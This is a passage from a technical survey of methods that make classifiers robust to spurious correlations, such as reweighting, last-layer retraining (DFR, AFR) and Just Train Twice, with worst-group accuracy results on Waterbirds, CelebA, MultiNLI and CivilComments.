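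Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent then tends to the direction that minimises $\sum_i w_i/(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}$ among those that classify every training example correctly, so examples with higher weights end up further from the boundary. They also analyse a problem with imbalanced classes and $\alpha=1$, where the best weight for the small class is about the cube of the usual one. With this weight, the error on balanced test data falls to zero as the training set grows, while the maximum-margin classifier's error is always at least one eighth. On Waterbirds, whose classes differ in size by a factor of 3.3, the cubed weight would be about 36.

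They tested the loss with neural networks on CelebA and on an imbalanced set of small photographs. Its test accuracy was consistently higher than that of cross-entropy with the same kind of reweighting, by up to 9 points, and it matched or exceeded other specialised methods. Zhai and colleagues show that the theory extends to weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values, so group DRO could use the same loss.

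Another approach is to change the model's output before it enters the loss. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) introduces the vector-scaling loss, which for two classes is

$$\log\left(1+e^{\iota_y}\,e^{-\delta_y z}\right).$$

The additive term $\iota_y$ multiplies the exponential by a constant, just as a weight does, so its effect also fades. The multiplier $\delta_y$ scales $z$ inside the exponent, so its effect lasts. In the limit, training finds the shortest $\theta$ for which every $\delta_y z$ is at least 1, so a class with a smaller multiplier gets a larger margin. If each multiplier is the square root of the class's share of the data, waterbirds get a margin 1.8 times that of landbirds. The same paper gives a version for groups.

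Wang and colleagues object that there is little guidance on how to choose the multipliers. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) adds that when one class is extremely rare, most of its examples are likely to be on the wrong side of the boundary, where a small multiplier can do harm. With $z=-4$, for instance, a multiplier of 0.5 reduces the logistic loss from 4.0 to 2.1, which weakens the correction where it is most needed.

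### Larger pretrained models

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on minority groups under reweighting, but they used small networks or linear classifiers on fixed features. LaBonte and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion when they fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five sizes of BERT, all pretrained, with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters.

With suitable class balancing, worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, larger models were no better or got worse, most severely on CivilComments. Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once models were large enough to fit all their training data, but it kept rising on Waterbirds and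 CelebA. The suitable method differed between benchmarks, so practitioners would first have to find it.

LaBonte and colleagues also revisited earlier experiments in which others had enlarged pretrained networks without balancing the classes. On Waterbirds, class balancing greatly increased the benefit of larger networks. On CelebA, it raised accuracy at every size but did not change how accuracy varied with size.

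They cannot fully explain why larger models do so well on Waterbirds and CelebA, but suggest that the core feature may be less noisy, relative to the shortcut, than in the model of Sagawa and colleagues. This would fit the memorising argument. If a pretrained network already recognises birds well, classifying by the bird leaves few examples to memorise, so the maximum-margin classifier is less likely to rely on the background. The effect of the weights may still fade, but the resulting classifier is better.

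### What changes in fine-tuning

Several assumptions behind the theorems fail when practitioners fine-tune a pretrained model. Most importantly, the theorems describe a limit that gradient descent approaches very slowly, while fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs. Models also do not always reach zero training loss. LaBonte and colleagues report that BERT never fitted MultiNLI completely at any model size, although the BERT model that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 came close.

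The wide-network theorems also assume a fully connected network that starts from random parameters and whose internal features hardly change during training. A pretrained network starts with features learned from other data, and fine-tuning can change them. It usually has convolutions or attention layers, and sometimes batch normalisation. Practitioners also tend to use optimisers such as AdamW, which shrinks the parameters at each step, instead of plain gradient descent. The choice of optimiser may matter less, because Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of the weights fade with Adam, a related optimiser.

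These differences may delay the fading, but they do not reliably prevent it. LaBonte and colleagues saw class upsampling and upweighting collapse on CelebA and CivilComments when they fine-tuned pretrained networks with AdamW.

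## Retraining the last layer on balanced data

The last layer is a natural place to apply balancing because it has far fewer parameters than the whole network and so is less able to fit every example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) call their version of last-layer retraining *deep feature reweighting* (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

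### The procedure

All the layers of a classifier except the last form its *feature extractor* $e$, which turns an input $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, the features $e(x)$. ResNet-50, the usual network for Waterbirds and CelebA, has 2,048 of them. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the features for each class. With two classes, one score $w\cdot e(x)+b$ is enough, and its sign gives the answer. DFR has five steps:

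1. Train the whole network by ERM on the unbalanced training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the others and compute the features of every example in a held-out set with known groups. On the benchmarks this is the validation set.
3. Balance the held-out set by group subsampling.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of the $m$ remaining examples, with labels $y_i=\pm1$:

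$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot e(x_i)+b)}\right)+\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the resulting weights.

The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each fit uses 532 images to set more than 2,000 parameters. The penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$, a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights, limits overfitting by pushing many weights to exactly zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging several fits also helps. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from about 85% with a single fit to 88.6% with three.

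Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. They set aside part of the training data (30% in one Waterbirds experiment) and use group DRO to retrain the last layer on it. They reason that group DRO overfits small groups when it trains a whole network, and that a single linear layer has much less capacity to overfit.

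### What ordinary training already encodes

DFR can only work if the features carry enough information about the core feature. To check this on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained each network by ERM on a different version of the training set, then tested them all on the same test birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
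|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a bird on the wrong background during fine-tuning. It does badly when background and bird conflict, but it recognises birds on a grey background about as well as the network trained on balanced images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two parts enter the last layer almost separately, new weights can shrink the background's part without changing the bird's part.

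Much of what the network learns about birds comes from pretraining on ImageNet, a large photo collection. When Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to the balanced Waterbirds validation images, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. When they trained the network on Waterbirds from random parameters, DFR reached only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, the order reverses, with 73.1% from ImageNet features alone and 85.0% from a network trained from scratch. So CelebA is the better evidence that ERM itself learns the core feature.

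A harder test used images that stacked two pictures. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the shortcut. The bottom half is the core feature and shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the shortcut always matched the core feature in training, the networks' worst-group accuracy was zero. A linear classifier fitted to their features on balanced data still recovered the core feature well for digits and clothing, but not for vehicles.

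Features that were never trained on clothing might still separate coats from dresses, so Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control. They trained networks on the top halves alone and refitted the last layer in the same way, which gave 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. With a perfect correlation, the original networks clearly beat this control only on digits, where they reached 99%. With a correlation of 99% or 95%, they beat it on all three. A small share of counterexamples in training was enough for the networks to encode the core feature, even when their last layers made little use of it.

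### Accuracy and cost against group DRO

The table gives worst-group test accuracy from Kirichenko and colleagues, who took the group DRO figures from earlier work. The CivilComments column uses the 16 overlapping groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
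| DFR on a balanced part of the training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| The same, with minority groups left out of the first stage | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

DFR trained on validation data beats group DRO or comes within about 1.5 points of it on every benchmark except MultiNLI. The comparison somewhat favours DFR, because group DRO uses the validation set only to choose settings, while DFR also trains on it. The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has group labels should train on them. That is sensible, but it means the results in the third row reflect extra data as well as a better method. In the fourth row, DFR uses no extra data and trails group DRO on all four benchmarks, including by 12 points on CivilComments.

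Part of that shortfall comes from reusing examples. A network fits its training examples closely, so its features for a blond man it has trained on can differ from its features for one it has never seen. A last layer fitted to features of training examples then meets a different distribution at test time. The fifth row supports this explanation, since leaving the minority groups out of the first stage and saving them for the second raises accuracy by eight points on both CelebA and CivilComments. Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from plots of Waterbirds features, in which the minority groups are more clearly separated from the majority in unseen images than in training images.

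DFR needs far fewer group labels and much less computation than group DRO. It needs group labels only for the validation images, of which Waterbirds has 1,199 and CelebA has 19,867. Group DRO also needs them for the training images, of which Waterbirds has 4,795 and CelebA has 162,770. Group DRO has to retrain the whole network for every combination of settings, while DFR trains it once and then tunes only the strength of the penalty, for which Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values. Once they had computed the features, fitting the last layer on 1.2 million images took them minutes on one graphics processor.

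The first stage needs little tuning either. With one poor choice of settings on Waterbirds, ERM scored 24.1%, and DFR still raised this to 88.0%. Retraining the last residual block (a group of several layers) on the balanced validation data, instead of only the last layer, lowered accuracy to 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA. Retraining all the layers from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%, because a few hundred images are too few to train a whole network.

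### Whether robust training improves the features

If ERM features are good enough, the gains from group DRO might also come mainly from the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the four benchmarks, satellite images and chest X-rays. The researchers trained networks with ERM, group balancing, class balancing and group DRO, then refitted the last layer of each on the same kind of balanced held-out data. Any remaining difference must come from the features.

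On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer raised ERM's score from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. After refitting, no robust method led ERM by more than one or two points on any of the datasets, even though Izmailov and colleagues searched over settings for group DRO and did not tune ERM for the worst group. On these datasets, then, group DRO mostly changes how the last layer weights features that ERM would have learned anyway.

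The choice of network and pretraining affected the features far more than the training objective did. Worst-group accuracy after refitting rose roughly linearly with accuracy on ordinary test data. Strong regularisation, which group DRO needs, did not improve the features on most benchmarks. With a ConvNeXt network, ERM followed by refitting reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. It reached only 50% on the satellite images, though this was the best result at the time. That task has 62 classes, and its test images come from later years than its training images, so much of the difficulty remains after the last layer is retrained on balanced data.

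### Why refitting works

DFR works because it fits the last layer to data in which the shortcut is useless. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports a result that is harder to explain. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar split the training data at random, ran ERM on one part and refitted the last layer on the other, balancing only the classes. This "free lunch", as they called it, beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points of worst-group accuracy, although both parts had the same skew between groups.

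Hill and colleagues first tried to explain it with a hypothesis that they later rejected. Late in training, a network's features for each class can shrink towards the class mean, which is known as *neural collapse*. Majority groups dominate these means, so the original last layer would be biased against minority examples. Collapse happens only on training data, so the held-out features would still be spread out, and gradient descent on them would move towards the maximum-margin classifier described above, which treats groups well in some settings.

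To measure collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_A$, with the spread between class means, $\Sigma_R$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\text{tr}\big(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $\Sigma_R^{\dagger}$ the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_R$, a substitute for an inverse when none exists. Full collapse would bring this to zero. Storing the two matrices for ResNet-50 would take 150 gigabytes, so Hill and colleagues estimated the trace with random vectors, which takes about two megabytes. The measure dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

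The test may miss some kinds of collapse. It uses 100,352 features per image, which is 2,048 features at each of 49 positions. This suggests that Hill and colleagues measured the features before the network averages over positions. The last layer receives only the averages, which could collapse while the features at individual positions still vary.

The evidence against the margin half of the hypothesis is stronger. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin classifier. The smallest margin in a group was also a poor predictor of that group's test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

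Their second hypothesis was that refitting helps when the held-out data are better balanced. They defined the *group ratio* as the size of a minority group divided by the size of the majority group in its class, and set it separately for the training and held-out sets to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. They discarded examples to reach each ratio, while keeping the classes balanced and the total amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM baseline on both the training and held-out examples.

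Refitting clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had the higher group ratio, and it did worse than ERM when the held-out set had the lower one. A network refitted at a given ratio scored about the same as one trained entirely at that ratio, especially on CivilComments. The worst-group accuracies of the two methods were also correlated, on average above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments and between 0.7 and 0.8 on CelebA and MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on the two image benchmarks with a transformer in place of ResNet-50.

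They then repeated the comparison on the benchmarks with their natural proportions. On each of the four benchmarks, refitting without balancing was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it. The improvement therefore does not come from the two-stage procedure itself.

Hill and colleagues attribute the gain from refitting to the baseline. LaBonte and colleagues used class upsampling in both stages, which leads to the collapse on CelebA and CivilComments described earlier. A linear layer on frozen features does not have this instability, so refitting recovers the lost accuracy. In the experiments by Hill and colleagues, class-balanced refitting matched the best class-balanced ERM model even when the first stage had used an unsuitable form of balancing, such as upweighting on CelebA. Practitioners therefore do not need to search for the form that suits each dataset. Three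 combinations of methods on CelebA and CivilComments beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation, so balance may not be the whole explanation. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set also matter.

### Balancing groups without naming them

Class-balanced refitting needs no group labels, and it works on the benchmarks where balancing the classes happens to balance the groups. The table lists the worst-group accuracies that LaBonte and colleagues measured and the smallest group's share of the class-balanced held-out data, calculated from the validation counts. CivilComments has four groups here, so its figures are higher than in the previous table.

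| Benchmark | Smallest group's share after class balancing | Class-balanced ERM | Class-balanced refitting | Group-balanced refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.0% | 81.9% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 18.6% | 61.4% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 3.0% | 67.2% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 69.2% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

The Waterbirds validation set has no skew between bird and background, so class-balanced and group-balanced refitting are the same method there, and their scores agree. On CivilComments, class balancing leaves the groups fairly close to equal, and the scores are close. On CelebA, blond men still make up 3% of the class-balanced data, and class balancing scores 13 points lower than group balancing. On MultiNLI, class balancing changes nothing, and refitting does worse than ERM.

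Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the first-stage model's own errors to estimate which examples need more weight. Their method, *automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), refits the last layer on held-out data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Held-out example $i$ gets the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\hat{p}_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma\hat{p}_j)},$$

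where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the first-stage model gives to the correct label, $\beta_{y}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, and $M$ is the size of the held-out set. The setting $\gamma\ge0$ controls how strongly errors count. With $\gamma=4.4$, an image to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 counts 50 times as much as one of the same class at 0.99. A model that relies on the background is most often wrong on minority groups, so these gain weight.

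In one example with four groups, a $\gamma$ of 4.4 gave the groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although the method never used the group labels. With $\gamma=0$, only the class factor remains and AFR reduces to class-balanced refitting. Hill and colleagues conclude that both methods' gains come mainly from implicit group balancing, and that DFR is probably the upper limit for refitting without group labels.

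### When equal weights are not the best

Giving every group the same weight is a convention, and theory suggests that a small class may need more than that. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study two classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread and opposite means. They fit a linear classifier with the squared loss to $n$ held-out examples with $d$ features, where $d$ is smaller than $n$ but comparable to it. The usual weight for the small class is the ratio of the class shares, $\pi_-/\pi_+$. In the limit of large $n$ and $d$, the weight that equalises the errors of the two classes is

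$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}=\frac{n_--d/2}{n_+-d/2},\qquad \delta=\frac{d}{n},$$

where $n_-$ and $n_+$ are the sizes of the large and the small class. The right-hand form, a rearrangement of theirs, shows what happens: fitting $d$ features costs each class the equivalent of $d/2$ examples, which hurts the small class more.

With 800 examples in the large class, 200 in the small class and 200 features, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. If the class means lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, a weight of 7 gives both classes an error of about 5.5%. Subsampling the large class to 200 examples also equalises the errors, but at about 9%. When the small class has no more than $d/2$ examples, no finite weight can balance the errors.

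The theory can still be applied to a ResNet, which has more features than most held-out sets have examples, because most of these features vary little or are correlated. Stromberg and colleagues count only the combinations of features needed to capture 99% of the variance, a rule they describe as heuristic. There are three such combinations on CelebA and two on a set of truck and aeroplane photographs. For straight hair, which appears in 21% of CelebA images, the formula then gives a weight of about 5.3 with 20 held-out images, compared with the usual 3.8, and the larger weight did much better on the worse class. With 1,000 images the two weights are nearly equal, and neither was the best in practice.

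On MultiNLI, by contrast, worst-group accuracy fell as Hill and colleagues raised the group ratio and the groups approached equal size. To explain this, they cite evidence from other researchers that the best mixture for MultiNLI over-represents the majority groups.

The two findings are compatible because the theory assumes that both classes are equally hard and differ only in size. Real groups also differ in difficulty and in how noisy their labels are. The theory also doesn't include a shortcut, which may be why its prediction that weighting beats subsampling fails on CelebA, where Hill and colleagues found that group-balanced refitting worked better with subsampling than with upsampling or upweighting. Where group labels are available, it is safer to tune the weights or to let the group losses determine them, as Nguyen and colleagues do with group DRO.

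### Shortcuts that remain in the features

Refitting the last layer changes how a classifier uses its features, but not the features themselves. Izmailov and colleagues measure how well features encode a shortcut, such as the background, by fitting a second linear classifier that predicts the shortcut instead of the label. Its accuracy must be the same before and after DFR, because the feature extractor is frozen. A classifier can therefore ignore the background while the network still encodes it, and fitting another last layer to skewed data can make the classifier rely on the background again. Training a whole network on balanced data can change the features too. In the digit experiment by Schrouff and colleagues described earlier, the colour could no longer be recovered from them.

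It is also uncertain whether the refitted classifier fully ignores the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but no malignant lesion does. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

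| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a gain of 21 points because they define the worst group as the one on which ERM does worst. After refitting, a different group, benign lesions without a patch, has the lowest accuracy. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy therefore rises by only 13 points, to 77.7%.

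The patch also still affects accuracy after refitting. Accuracy is higher on lesions with a patch than on those without one, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 points for benign ones. The experiment may have caused this. Every patch on a malignant image is pasted and every patch on a benign image is real, so a classifier that can tell pasted patches from real ones has a new shortcut, even in balanced data.

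Le and colleagues then looked at individual features and found that DFR had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. It discarded some features that responded only to patches and kept some that responded only to lesions. But it also kept features that focused on the lesion when there was no patch and on the patch when there was one.

A classifier that uses a mixed feature may not rely on the shortcut. If one feature equals the core signal plus the shortcut and another equals the shortcut alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves only the core signal. But the penalty in DFR discourages such pairs, and subtraction cannot recover the lesion signal from a feature that stops responding to the lesion when a patch appears. There are also few examples, and Le and colleagues caution that their maps of where each feature focuses may be inaccurate.

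The core feature can also be weak in the last layer because earlier layers discarded part of it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fit a linear classifier to the features from every layer, using balanced data and a penalty that removes whole features. They keep the features with the largest weights and fit a new classifier to them, using balanced data that the network has not trained on.

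Compared with DFR, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 is smaller than the variation between runs, so only the CelebA result clearly supports the method. Most of the selected features still came from the later layers, which suggests that the last layer usually retains most of the relevant information. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more came from early layers, which they suspect is due to strong shortcuts there.

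Last-layer retraining was more limited when Kirichenko and colleagues tried to use it to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. On images whose shape and texture conflict, the original network classified by shape 21% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with the natural texture removed raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81%.

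## Working without group labels

The group labels that group DRO and deep feature reweighting rely on are slow to collect. On CivilComments, for instance, annotators have to mark every identity a comment mentions. Many methods therefore guess the groups from the training data, then balance the guessed groups or run group DRO on them.

### Just Train Twice

The best known of these methods is Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues. It relies on the observation that a network with limited capacity or little training tends to learn the shortcut first and misclassify the examples that contradict it. The network's errors can then stand in for the missing group labels. The method has four steps:

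1. Train a first network by ERM for a small number of epochs, $T$.
2. Run it on the training set and collect every example that it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new set by ERM.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y)).$$

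If the first network trains too briefly, its errors have little to do with the shortcut, and if it trains for too long, it fits every example and the error set is empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network's training time $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs, and lower outside that range.

The table gives the worst-group accuracies Liu and colleagues report. Learning from Failure, an earlier method, trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and gives more weight to the examples on which the biased network does poorly.

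| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR training | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues point out that balancing the classes alone does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so the 95% is weak evidence that guessing the groups helps.

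The gains mostly disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM as thoroughly as the other methods. JTT then clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments, by 67.8% to 61.3%, where class upsampling scored 67.5%. On CelebA, JTT scored 75.6%, below ERM's 79.7%, and JTT's results varied by 7.7 points between runs.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to examine the error sets afterwards. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up only 19.1% of the error set, which therefore had about 257 images. The table shows the error set's approximate make-up, calculated from their figures, and each group's weight in the second network's training set if $\lambda$ is 50.

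| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set | Share after repeating errors 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land | 73% | 1% | 21% |
| landbird, water | 4% | 27% | 20% |
| waterbird, land | 1% | 19% | 14% |
| waterbird, water | 22% | 53% | 44% |

More than half of the first network's errors are waterbirds on water, where the shortcut holds. It gets them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. JTT therefore combines rough class balancing with rough group balancing. Its weights reduce the share of the data in which the background matches the bird from 95% to about 65%.

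The class balancing is useful in itself. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore depends on having the right mix of groups in the error set and hardly at all on which images represent each group.

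On CelebA, about 85% of JTT's error set is blond but only 9.4% is blond men, so JTT is close to plain class balancing on this dataset. This may be why class upsampling did at least as well in the tuned comparison. On MultiNLI, the error set contains about 30% of the training pairs, but only 2.2% of that set belongs to the worst group. The shortcut appears in few of these pairs, so most of the first network's errors have other causes.

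JTT also shares the weakness of CVaR training to mislabelled examples, since it repeats every wrong label in the error set $\lambda$ times.

Unlike CVaR training, JTT chooses only once which examples to emphasise. Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters by updating the error set during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20 epochs and 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs.

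They also tracked which images CVaR training emphasised. Waterbirds on land made up 1% to 10% of these at different points in training, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. This is probably because an example leaves the high-loss set as soon as the network fits it, and the network can then drift back to the shortcut.

### Measuring the guesses

The *recall* of a guessed minority set is the share of the worst group that it includes, and its *precision* is the share of the set that belongs to the worst group. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), Zhu, Cui and colleagues compared three ways of guessing the minority set in the Waterbirds training data, all using image features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

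| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of CLIP used without training on the task | 46.4% | 15.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 24.1% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 80.4% | 44.3% |

Project-Probe-Aggregate makes its first classifier more biased on purpose, and has three steps:

1. **Project.** CLIP turns a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" into a list of numbers in the same space as its image features. The method removes from each image's features whatever lies along the class phrases, and fits a linear classifier to the rest. With less information about the bird, the classifier leans harder on the background.
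2. **Probe.** Each class splits into two guessed groups, the images that the biased classifier gets right and those that it gets wrong. A second linear classifier learns to predict the guessed group from the full features, with an adjustment for group size.
3. **Aggregate.** Adding the weights of the two guessed groups in each class gives the final classifier, which predicts only the class.

Linear regression shows why the first step works. Suppose bird and background each take the values $+1$ and $-1$ and match in 95% of images, which gives a correlation of 0.9. If the bird alone determines the label, a regression on both features puts a weight of 1 on the bird and 0 on the background. If the regression uses only the background, the weight on it rises to 0.9.

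The higher precision is less of an advantage than it looks, because Waterbirds has two minority groups. A set that identified both perfectly would contain all 56 waterbirds on land and all 184 landbirds on water, so its precision for the first group would be 23.3%, about the same as JTT's 24.1%. Based on the published figures, the set that Project-Probe-Aggregate finds has about 102 images, of which 45 are waterbirds on land. At most 57 can be landbirds on water, so the method misses at least two thirds of that group. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, ERM's accuracy was almost as low on landbirds on water (73.3%) as on waterbirds on land (72.6%).

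### Clusters as groups

Another approach is to cluster examples by their features, without using errors. *K-means* clustering starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Group DRO can then use the clusters as groups. This works if examples that share a shortcut lie close together, but the algorithm doesn't favour shortcuts over other sources of similarity.

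Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, used clusters in place of group labels on a dataset of tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Some markers of African American English correlate with the toxic labels in this data, so a classifier can use dialect as a shortcut. They converted each tweet into features with a network built to capture sentence meaning, then sorted the tweets into eight clusters. Group DRO on these clusters had a worst-group accuracy of 32.8%, against 34.3% for ERM. The clusters probably follow topic more than dialect, since they are based on meaning.

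Their explanation is that group DRO can only raise or lower the weight of a whole group. Suppose the shortcut $S$ and the label $Y$ are each 0 or 1, and half of the examples in each of two groups have $S=1$. In the first group, every example with $S=1$ has $Y=1$, and those with $S=0$ split evenly between the labels. In the second, every example with $S=0$ has $Y=0$, and those with $S=1$ split evenly.

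The shortcut is right for 75% of the examples in each group, so it is right for 75% of any mixture of the two. To discourage the shortcut, training would need to put more weight on the examples with $S=1$ and $Y=0$, which contradict it. These are all in the second group, but raising that group's weight also raises the weight of twice as many examples with $S=0$ and $Y=0$, which support the shortcut.

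Zhou and colleagues built the same conflict into real data. They split CelebA into two groups, one in which all the men have dark hair and one in which all the women do. For MultiNLI, they mixed sentence pairs with different negation words and labels, and they grouped the tweets by the four dialects, ignoring the toxicity labels. They then measured accuracy on the true worst group.

| Data | ERM | Group DRO, correct groups | Group DRO, wrong groups | Group-conditional DRO, wrong groups |
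|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With the wrong groups, group DRO loses nearly all of its advantage over ERM. Upsampling these groups on CelebA did no better, at 44.2%.

The last column shows *group-conditional DRO*, the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose. It weights both the groups and the examples inside each group, so a high-loss example can gain weight without the rest of its group. Larger groups have a smaller fraction of their examples upweighted, because the few examples that contradict a shortcut are easily outweighed there. On the eight clusters of tweets, the method reached 45.1%, though average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.7%.

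### Inferring environments

*Invariant learning* compares parts of the training data, called environments, that differ in how reliable a shortcut is. It looks for a classifier that works equally well in all of them. A common test is whether scaling the classifier's output up or down would lower the loss in any environment. A classifier that relies on the background fails this test because more confident answers would lower the loss where the background usually matches the bird, and less confident answers would lower it where the background often conflicts with the bird.

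Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues, takes an ordinary trained classifier and searches for the split of the training data on which the classifier fails the test most badly. If the classifier relies on the background, the split should separate the images where background and bird match from those where they conflict.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, ran EIIL on handwritten digits with a misleading colour, and the inferred split matched the true one for over 95% of examples. Invariant learning on the inferred environments then reached 58.5% average test accuracy, and group DRO reached 68.2%. Their own method reached 72.6%. It penalises the last layer for using directions in which the features of one class differ between colours. Results varied between runs by 7.0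 points for group DRO and 5.5 for their method, so it is uncertain which of the two is more accurate.

The most recent method of this kind is from August 2026. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, argue that EIIL and JTT take their groups from one network and then train another, for which the groups may be unsuitable. ProME infers the environments from the network in training:

1. Train by ERM for a few epochs, and compute for each class $c$ a prototype $\mu_c$, the normalised mean of its examples' features.
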